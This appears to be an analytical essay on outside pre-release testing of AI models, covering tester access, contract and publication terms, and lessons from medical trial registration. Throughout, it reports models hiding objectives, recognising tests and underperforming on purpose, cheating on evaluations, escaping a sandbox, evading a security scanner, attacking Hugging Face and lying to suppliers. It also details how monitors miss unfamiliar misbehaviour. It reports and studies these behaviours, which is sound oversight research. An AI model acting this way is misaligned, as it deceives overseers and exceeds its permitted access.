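With the shallowest access, testers send requests through an API and see the answers a customer would see. A developer can give deeper access by switching off its external filters, supplying a version that rarely refuses, or showing the model's raw chain of thought. It can also share information, such as internal test results or details of the training data. The deepest technical access is to the model's weights, which lets testers study what happens inside the model or retrain it. Deeper access also increases what could be stolen, so developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some of it.

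Testers of the same model don't always get the same access. OpenAI switched off the external biological filters when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, but the model itself still refused many requests on one set of laboratory tasks, which limited what SecureBio could conclude. CAISI received a checkpoint that refused less often. CAISI's testers found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security compared with a helpful-only version of GPT-5, and they could be more confident that refusals hadn't caused them to miss one.

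METR could see GPT-5's reasoning when it tested the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of that reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Without the reasoning and OpenAI's answers, METR could have measured much the same scores but would have had less reason to believe them. Although METR had access four weeks before release, it did not assess whether GPT-5 was aligned.

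A 2025 exercise at Anthropic is one of the few attempts to test how much more testers find with deeper access to a model with a known problem. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes how Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers during training. Marks and colleagues taught their model about supposed errors in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong.

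Four teams, who did not know about the objective, then examined the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal workings and probing its behaviour. The fourth team, which could use the model only through an API, did not find the objective.

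The organisers knew there was something to find, so this is the kind of check Kaur recommends. But four teams are too few to measure d precisely. At 95% confidence, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and one failure in one attempt with a rate as high as 95%. The fourth team may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

Still, the result should worry anyone who relies on outside tests for hidden objectives. METR's list of what OpenAI gave it for a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 includes the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. That is generous by current standards, but the list includes neither the weights nor the training data. The team that failed also lacked both, although the model it tested did not reason at length before answering, and a readable chain of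 thought might have revealed the objective.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5.

Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. In a statement co-written for the system card, Apollo explained that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and warned in the statement that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

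This is an unusually clear statement that a likelihood ratio is close to 1. If a dangerous model would recognise Apollo's tests and behave well in them, good behaviour is about as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Apollo needed time to build tests that the model would be less likely to recognise, since running the same tests for another month would not have helped.

Apollo could have published only the first half of its result, that it had found no egregious misalignment. That would have been true and would have reassured many readers.

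AISI had three working days with the same model and did report results. It tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage research on AI safety and found no instances. It also looked at whether the model could recognise a test:

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 2.3% | 11.0% | 11.4% |
| Picked out the test from two conversations | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 45.5% | 12.5% | 15% |

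Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested much less often than the older models but was better at recognizing tests when asked. A tester who counted only the mentions would have concluded that test awareness was declining. Apollo, using different tests, found that the model often mentioned being tested, so even a simple count of mentions depends heavily on the setup.

AISI found no sabotage, but it warned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or only when confident that nobody would catch it. The finding is therefore weak evidence of safety. AISI's other findings are more solid. For example, it could directly observe and count refusals to help with safety research, which occurred in 26% of interactions with Opus 4.6 and about 60% with the two older models.

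The most striking outside result on Opus 4.6 came from Andon Labs, which was measuring how well the model could run a simulated vending-machine business, not testing its safety. The model colluded on prices, lied to suppliers and told a customer that a refund was coming when it had not sent one. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise profits, which probably encouraged this. But they also gave it a long task to concentrate on, which may be a better way to observe its conduct than a scenario it recognises as a test of honesty.

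### How common test recognition has become

Apollo Research's pre-release work, summarised in *A Science of Scheming*, found similar problems in models other than Opus 4.6. A snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong awareness of testing and underperformed on purpose. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness the group had observed so far.

Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 show how hard the data can be to interpret. In one test, Apollo gives a model an incentive to score below 50% and checks whether it deliberately does badly. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6%, and it was the first OpenAI model that did not underperform on any of Apollo's tests of this kind. But in 52% of the samples with the incentive, and 0% of those without it, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that its alignment was being tested. GPT-5.5 may be more honest than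 its predecessors, or it may have done well because it recognised the test.

Apollo often states its overall conclusions as comparisons. For example, it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. This comparison is useful if the older models are known to be safe, but Apollo tested them in similar ways and with similar difficulties. Anthropic says METR's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 produced findings consistent with its own view that the model's risk in automated AI research is low, but a test with little chance of finding a problem would usually produce such findings too.

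Reading the chain of thought has been the main way to catch a model that only pretends to cooperate with a test, and it may be getting less reliable. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could also underperform on tests without being detected, though OpenAI says it mostly saw this when it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall.

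On September 28, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. This result and the earlier one can both be true because they come from different tests, but a reader who had only the system card would have missed the later result.

### When the model cheats

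A model can also spoil a test by cheating. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same standard software. In some tasks, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

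The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do and pushes the estimate beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

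The effect of cheating on the estimate has grown quickly. Counting cheating as success roughly doubled the estimate for GPT-5.4 and multiplied it by at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends little on METR's own measurement. A reader who knew only that an independent evaluator had tested the model would not have guessed this. METR discloses it in its report, along with OpenAI's right to review the text.

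METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring. It argued that OpenAI had caught and disclosed this fairly visible misbehaviour, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

METR's argument is coherent, though it may seem that METR would worry whatever happened. If visible misbehaviour is a reassuring sign that detection works, its absence must be at least slightly less reassuring. An outside tester could not distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour. Apollo raises the same question in a July 2026 paper, which found that the reinforcement learning used on production models makes them more inclined to seek whatever they believe their grader rewards. METR says that a traditional pre-release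 evaluation cannot settle the question, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Embedded assessments are one attempt to provide that access.

### Failures that appeared only in use

Companies already have that access, and they miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, it behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught.

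In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the task's public instructions said to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a security scanner that had blocked it.

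OpenAI says that many of its controls checked actions one at a time, but the problem was a long series of actions that might each look acceptable. Tests designed for shorter tasks had the same weakness. A ten-minute test cannot find a flaw that appears only after an hour of persistence, so its d is zero however many times the tester repeats it.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. After several weeks of renewed use, it had seen no serious circumvention. This is OpenAI's own account, and replaying known failures is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle unknown ones. But OpenAI did disclose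 an adverse finding, which a company interested only in publicity would have had reason to withhold.

OpenAI had already measured how much harder it is to catch an unfamiliar problem. For GPT-5.5, it tested an automated monitor that rates misbehaviour in internal coding sessions from 0 to 4. Staff had labelled 21 real sessions as level 3, and over repeated runs the monitor gave them at least that rating 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed the relevant category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate an unforeseen problem. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases as at least level 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Human reviewers mainly read sessions rated 3 or 4, so an unfamiliar problem might reach them less than half the time.

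These figures describe a company's monitor, but readers need the same kind of figures from outside testers and almost never get them.

The July account also raises doubts about testing just before release, since OpenAI's model caused trouble while only staff could use it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wrote on X that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. Apollo has called for outsiders to assess training runs as well as finished models.

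Testing has become riskier. Axios reported that OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a routine hacking evaluation. It had identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

Incidents like these give developers a reason to restrict outside testing just as testing becomes more important. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic paused some external hacking evaluations after an episode involving AISI, and tightened its containment and monitoring. It later left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, although AISI had tested Mythos 5. eWeek could not say why Anthropic let AISI test one model but not the other. In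 Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor, but the company cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour.

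## Who controls what testers may say

Anthropic could leave AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 because developers choose their own testers. Developers may also pay the testers, own the results and decide what the testers can publish. A tester can be independent in one of these ways but not in another. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

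Readers can learn more by asking who selected a tester, who paid, who owns the results and who may publish them than by asking whether the tester is independent.

A developer that selects the tester can pick a weak one, which lowers d, the chance that testing finds a serious flaw. Payment may affect how hard testers look and how bluntly they write. Data ownership matters later, when someone wants to reuse the data to compare models or check a claim. Publication control, the developer's right to approve, delay, edit or block what a tester says publicly, directly affects q, the chance that an adverse finding reaches the public. It can also override the other three factors, because even an unpaid tester who was picked by lottery and owns all the data can't help readers if the developer stops the report.

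### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. It calls the excerpts illustrative, and they may come from several contracts, so possibly no single tester agreed to all of them.

One excerpt allows testers to use their work in research and academic papers if the use is not commercial, they disclose no confidential information without written permission, and they first submit the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". They need this approval even for a paper that contains nothing confidential. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and has no list of acceptable reasons for refusing. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it may well do so, but the published wording doesn't limit its review to those grounds.

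The same excerpt doesn't settle who owns a tester's work. Either the tester "retains" the right to use its own work, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. OpenAI would need to license the right back only if it owned the work, so some testers presumably sign over what they produce.

OpenAI's confidential information includes its non-public models, their outputs, and anything a tester creates or discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date the tester wants to publish, and the definition also covers "versions and snapshots". A finding about the final version therefore leaves this category at launch, but findings about earlier checkpoints or helpful-only models stay in it because OpenAI never releases those versions.

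This is a serious limitation, since the most informative findings are often about versions the public never gets. SecureBio's adverse finding about GPT-6.2 Astra concerned an early variant, and AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked against safeguards that OpenAI later changed. Both findings became public, the first in SecureBio's own report and the second in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI evidently allows some embarrassing results to be published, but under terms like these, readers depend on it to agree each time.

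Another excerpt makes the tester's work product and the terms of the agreement confidential, so testers bound by it can't freely tell readers what they have agreed to. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its approval rights, because outsiders would otherwise know much less about them.

In another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which testers must keep confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra came out little more than two years apart, so many findings would be mostly of historical interest by the time a tester could publish them freely.

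That excerpt also has exceptions that let researchers publish non-commercial work on versions anyone can use. They can also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. But none of the published excerpts has an exception for a tester who thinks a model is about to cause serious harm.

The terms on payment are better. OpenAI promises not to tie payment to results, which rules out the crudest kind of influence, but a developer that pays regardless of the results can still decide whom to hire next time.

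### METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note on independence, a rare account of such terms from the tester's side. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that these teams would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other changes it considered problematic. It was free to publish anything that depended only on public information.

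However, METR adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. That right would have covered METR's main conclusions about automated AI research and about OpenAI's ability to catch dangerous misbehaviour, since both rested partly on information OpenAI had shared.

METR concludes that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still calls the arrangement an excellent step forward, and it supports trying methods of outside evaluation before adding the friction of a formal oversight relationship. That is reasonable for a pilot, but a developer who cites METR's work as proof of oversight is claiming more than METR does.

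The note is good evidence about this one report but weaker evidence about developers' reviews in general, because a note like this can appear only on a published report. If a developer blocked a report entirely, a tester under terms like OpenAI's might be unable to say so. There is no sign that this has happened, but those terms might have kept it from becoming public.

The approval requirement seems to have been new in August 2025, when METR's report on GPT-5 noted that it applied to no other report on METR's website. The site already had reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. METR attributed the requirement to the sensitive information it had received. Deeper access thus came with tighter control over publication, which can leave readers no better off. If deeper access doubles d but the approval requirement halves q, a clean public record provides exactly as much evidence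 of safety as before. METR's account suggests that q fell by much less than half, so readers probably gained overall, but they have to take that largely on trust.

### Other developers and governments

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have published comparable contract terms, but there is some indirect evidence about Anthropic's. METR didn't need Anthropic's approval for its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic printed Apollo's warning that its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were no evidence for or against the model's alignment. So Anthropic has allowed awkward statements to be published, though it may have had the power to stop some of them. Outsiders know even less about Google DeepMind, which did not name its testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

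Government institutes don't need developers' money, but they need developers' consent to test an unreleased model. Their full terms on publication don't seem to be public either. AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks 25 days after the model's release, so it can publish unflattering results about at least some models after release. CAISI gave no results when it announced its evaluations, and outsiders can't tell whether the developers, the government or both wanted them left out.

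### What medical editors demanded in 2001

Medical researchers had been signing similar contracts for years. *Thyroid Storm*, a 1997 editorial by Drummond Rennie, later a co-author of *Seeding Trials*, described one notorious case. Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, had found that the thyroid drug Synthroid was no better than cheaper versions. The drug's manufacturer had paid for the study, and her contract barred her from publishing without its written consent. In 1995 she withdrew her paper from a leading journal shortly before it was due to appear, and it was not published until 1997.

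In 2001 the editors of eleven medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, responded to such terms in a joint editorial, available as *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, 2007). The editors wrote that some researchers had little or no say in a trial's design and no access to its raw data, and that sponsors sometimes buried unfavourable results. Researchers accepted these conditions because they knew the sponsor would otherwise find someone else. Commercial research firms were already receiving 60% of the drug industry's research grants in the United States, and academics 40%.

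The editors wanted contracts to give researchers a substantial say in the study's design, access to the raw data, responsibility for analysing and interpreting it, and the right to publish. They would refuse any paper from a study whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. A sponsor could review the manuscript for a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, so that it could file for patents, but it could not obstruct publication of the full results, including unfavourable ones.

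| | Selects the tester | Pays | Owns the results | Controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts | OpenAI | OpenAI offers payment | tester, or OpenAI with a licence back | OpenAI must approve |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | not public | OpenAI must approve |
| Testers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind | the developer | mostly not public | not public | not public |
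| AISI and CAISI | by agreement with the developer | governments | not public | not public |
| Medical editors' standard | the sponsor | the sponsor | researchers own the manuscript | researchers, after a limited review |

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would be unpublishable under the editors' standard, even though OpenAI blocked nothing in it. The standard rules out any study whose sponsor can withhold results, whether or not it does. This seems harsh on METR, but it means readers don't have to guess what happened during the review.

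The editors' demands for a say in the design and for raw data also apply to AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI set the range of dates and asked for one of the seven questions. They agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

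They also had to ask OpenAI for data, since they couldn't search its systems. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this selection, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that their dataset included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A right to publish would have been much less useful with only the first batch of data.

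The medical editors could enforce their rule because drug companies wanted to publish in their journals. AI evaluations mostly appear on testers' websites and in system cards, so no editor can refuse them. Even in medicine, the rule depended on authors' honesty. The *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the journals behind the 2001 editorial, published the ADVANTAGE paper two years later without its editors knowing the trial's marketing purpose.

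### Whether funding affects findings

The best evidence on this also comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the international medical evidence network Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The data on harms were too sparse to show whether there was a difference.

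The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, much like the suspected marketing trials that Barbour and colleagues examined. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Some of the gap may be innocent, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work. The rest presumably comes from choices that standard checks don't cover, such as a weak comparison drug or a generous reading of the results.

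OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results doesn't remove this concern, since a sponsor can influence a study without paying for a particular answer. But the 27% should not be applied to AI testing, because drug trials and model evaluations are very different and nobody seems to have compared funded and unfunded testers of the same AI models. A first comparison could have both kinds of tester write conclusions from the same data.

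### Wanting to be invited again

OpenAI doesn't pay METR, but it could end METR's access to unreleased models, which METR needs more than a fee. The risk of losing access can influence what a tester says even if the developer never makes a threat.

There is direct evidence that testers' reliance on companies affects how they write their reports. Wijk and colleagues disclose in a footnote that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies. While investigating the attack on Hugging Face, they were conscious that they might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

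Testers gain little by admitting this, so the admission is credible. Whatever pressure the investigators felt, their report was critical and made the main facts public. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

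OpenAI's feedback on the Hugging Face report went beyond redactions. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. These edits may have made the report fairer, but readers cannot judge this without an earlier draft to compare. METR, by contrast, says it did not change the tone of the GPT-5.6 Sol report.

The investigators' motive was partly public-spirited, since they wanted companies to keep volunteering information about incidents. That may make the pressure to soften findings harder to resist. A tester who softens a sentence to protect its income knows this is wrong, but one who does it so that the next company will also grant access may think it is helping. It may even be right, if the sentence is minor and the access is good.

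Developers also face some pressure to keep evaluators who criticise them. Few organisations can do this work, and a developer that dropped a respected evaluator after a harsh report would look as if it had something to hide.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Testers also depend on the developer's staff to explain how systems work and find the data. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

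The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (relayed in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

OpenAI's public account is less specific. The company said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not describe the violations or link them to METR or Hugging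 Face.

The researchers gave their side in a four-page letter on October 8 and in separate posts. They denied any foul play in their dealings with METR, and denied leaking concerns to The Information, a technology news site, about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to Forlini, Wang replied that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

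Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI may be unable to describe the violations without revealing what it was trying to protect, and people who have just lost their jobs have reason to present their conduct favourably. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Only Korbak says OpenAI gave METR as the reason, so it would be wrong to say the company fired all three for talking to an evaluator.

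The dismissals could weaken outside testing even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who works with an evaluator must constantly judge how much to share. If employees see colleagues dismissed and don't know exactly what was forbidden, the safe choice is to share less. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke in some depth to Wijk and colleagues, who say the conversations helped them. If such staff become guarded, d falls even if no contract changes.

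In their letter, the three researchers worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI agreed to take in embedded assessors the following month, so it did not abandon outside assessment altogether, but it is unclear how freely its staff will talk to them.

### Why developers want to review reports

Developers have good reasons to read a report before it comes out. Testers with deep access may learn how a model was trained, which competitors would want to know. A full account of a jailbreak would show attackers how to repeat it. Testers also make mistakes, which someone who knows the system can often catch quickly. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of the agents' project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

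Testers also benefit when developers review their reports. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property, and thinks it valuable that companies can share technical details in confidence. Without a right of review, a developer would probably share less, which would limit what its testers could find.

### A narrower right

None of these reasons requires a general right of approval. To protect trade secrets, a developer only needs to be able to remove particular details. The Hugging Face investigation came closer to that narrower arrangement. OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other non-public information, but it worked with the investigators on wording that told readers what kind of information was missing. For example, the private version of the report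 had more than 100 direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets.

The report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes it, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the investigators describe it, the investigators would have had to change that statement. Readers would then have known that the report was incomplete, though not what was missing.

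This is an improvement on silent approval, but the developer's right to remove non-public information is still broad, because nearly everything in such an investigation is non-public. A contract could narrow the right by letting the developer remove technical details but never a conclusion about risk. Some conclusions might then appear without all of their evidence. Those would deserve less weight, but readers would still learn more than if the developer had removed them.

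Dangerous details need similar treatment. A tester can report that a jailbreak works, how long it took to find and what range of requests it works on, without publishing the jailbreak itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes AISI's attack in much this way. Before the developer's review, the tester could also publish a hash of the full report, as Anthropic does for unpatched software flaws, so that it can later prove what it had found.

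To deal with factual errors, the developer needs only a right to comment. It would point out the mistakes, the tester would decide what to correct, and the developer could publish a reply if it still disagreed. OpenAI's informal understanding with METR was fairly close to this, except that METR had no contract to rely on if OpenAI changed its mind.

The review also needs a deadline, after which the tester may publish. The medical editors' 30 to 60 days would be too long for most pre-release tests. SecureBio's whole test of GPT-6.2 Astra took 19 days, so a 60-day review could keep a warning from the public until well after launch. A week or two should usually be enough to check for secrets and mistakes, with more time for a flaw the developer is still fixing.

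A developer that reviews only for confidentiality and accuracy would give up little by putting these limits in its contracts. Its lawyers might object that nobody can predict what a tester will learn, and that a broad right to review is an easy way to protect the company. The company might also respond to a narrower right by sharing less. That would be a loss, but the tester could at least report what it had asked for and not received.

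Even a well-drafted contract of this kind protects only the reports that testers write. A tester might run five evaluations and write up only the three that gave tidy results, or drop a project after a discouraging conversation with the developer. Without a report, there would be no redaction statement, and readers would have no reason to look for a missing report unless they knew the test had begun.

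## What advance registration changed in medicine and could change for AI

Medical researchers also had trouble with studies that nobody wrote up. Their main answer was registration, which means publicly recording a study's question, its methods and the outcomes it will measure before anyone knows the results. They have done this on a large scale for about twenty years, and other researchers have measured how well it worked.

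### Missing trials and switched outcomes

A medical journal can mislead its readers even if every number in it is correct. A company may publish only the trials that went well. Researchers may also measure a dozen outcomes and, after seeing the data, present the most favorable one as the trial's main outcome.

To find out how many trials are missing, one needs a complete list. The FDA has such a list for new drugs, because companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to get a drug approved. Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with the medical literature in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They looked at 74 trials of 12 antidepressants:

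| FDA's view of the trial | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA judged that 51% were. The drugs also looked about a third more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had held papers back or the journals had rejected them.

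Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had negative or questionable results. So a doctor who knew about a trial but couldn't find a paper on it could have guessed how it went. But most doctors had no way of knowing that the trial existed.

Switching outcomes can do as much damage. Suppose researchers test a useless drug on 14 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. If they can choose the main outcome after seeing the results, the drug will pass about 51% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

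### The editors' rule and the 2007 law

A 1997 US law created a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, but many researchers ignored it at first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which wrote the 2001 editorial on sponsors' contracts, announced that its journals would publish only registered trials. From 2005, researchers had to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. The registration rate rose by 73% within five months that year.

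With the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, Congress then required sponsors to register many drug and device trials. As *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains, the sponsor must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must also post a summary of the results on the register itself within 12 months of the last measurement of the main outcome, so it can't blame a journal for a delay.

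The detailed rules did not take effect until January 2017. They still exclude many studies, including the earliest drug trials and all purely observational studies. ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and most of them fell outside the legal duty, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

### Whether fewer results went missing

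Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, researchers had published seven (47%) transparently, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Journal articles exaggerated the older drugs' effect by about 32% and the newer drugs' effect by about 21%. The exaggeration for the newer drugs fell to roughly zero when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

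Of the 15 trials the paper lists, eight have a registry number. All eight were published, although two appeared only in a pooled analysis that made them look positive. Of the seven without a registry number, only one was published. This fits the idea that registration makes it harder to leave a trial unpublished, but five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could explain most of the difference.

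Another before-and-after comparison looks even better for the law. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Of the 29 non-positive trials from before the law, 10 went unpublished and another seven were published with a misleading interpretation. There were only six non-positive trials after the law, and all were published, one with a misleading interpretation. Turner and colleagues point out that this research covered only "pivotal" trials, a label that trials often get after they have succeeded.

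They think the policy changes probably played a major part in the improvement. They also accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway, since antidepressants got an unusual amount of both.

### The fall in positive heart trials

People often cite *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) as the most dramatic evidence for registration. The paper covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of 25 (8%) from 2000 on.

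All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If those researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after the trial, their success rate might have stayed close to that of the earlier trials.

Kaplan and Irvin tested some rival explanations and found, for example, that the later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective alternative instead of a placebo. But they say they can't infer a cause. The registered trials were also the later ones, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add much, and the institute had become more closely involved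 in running its trials.

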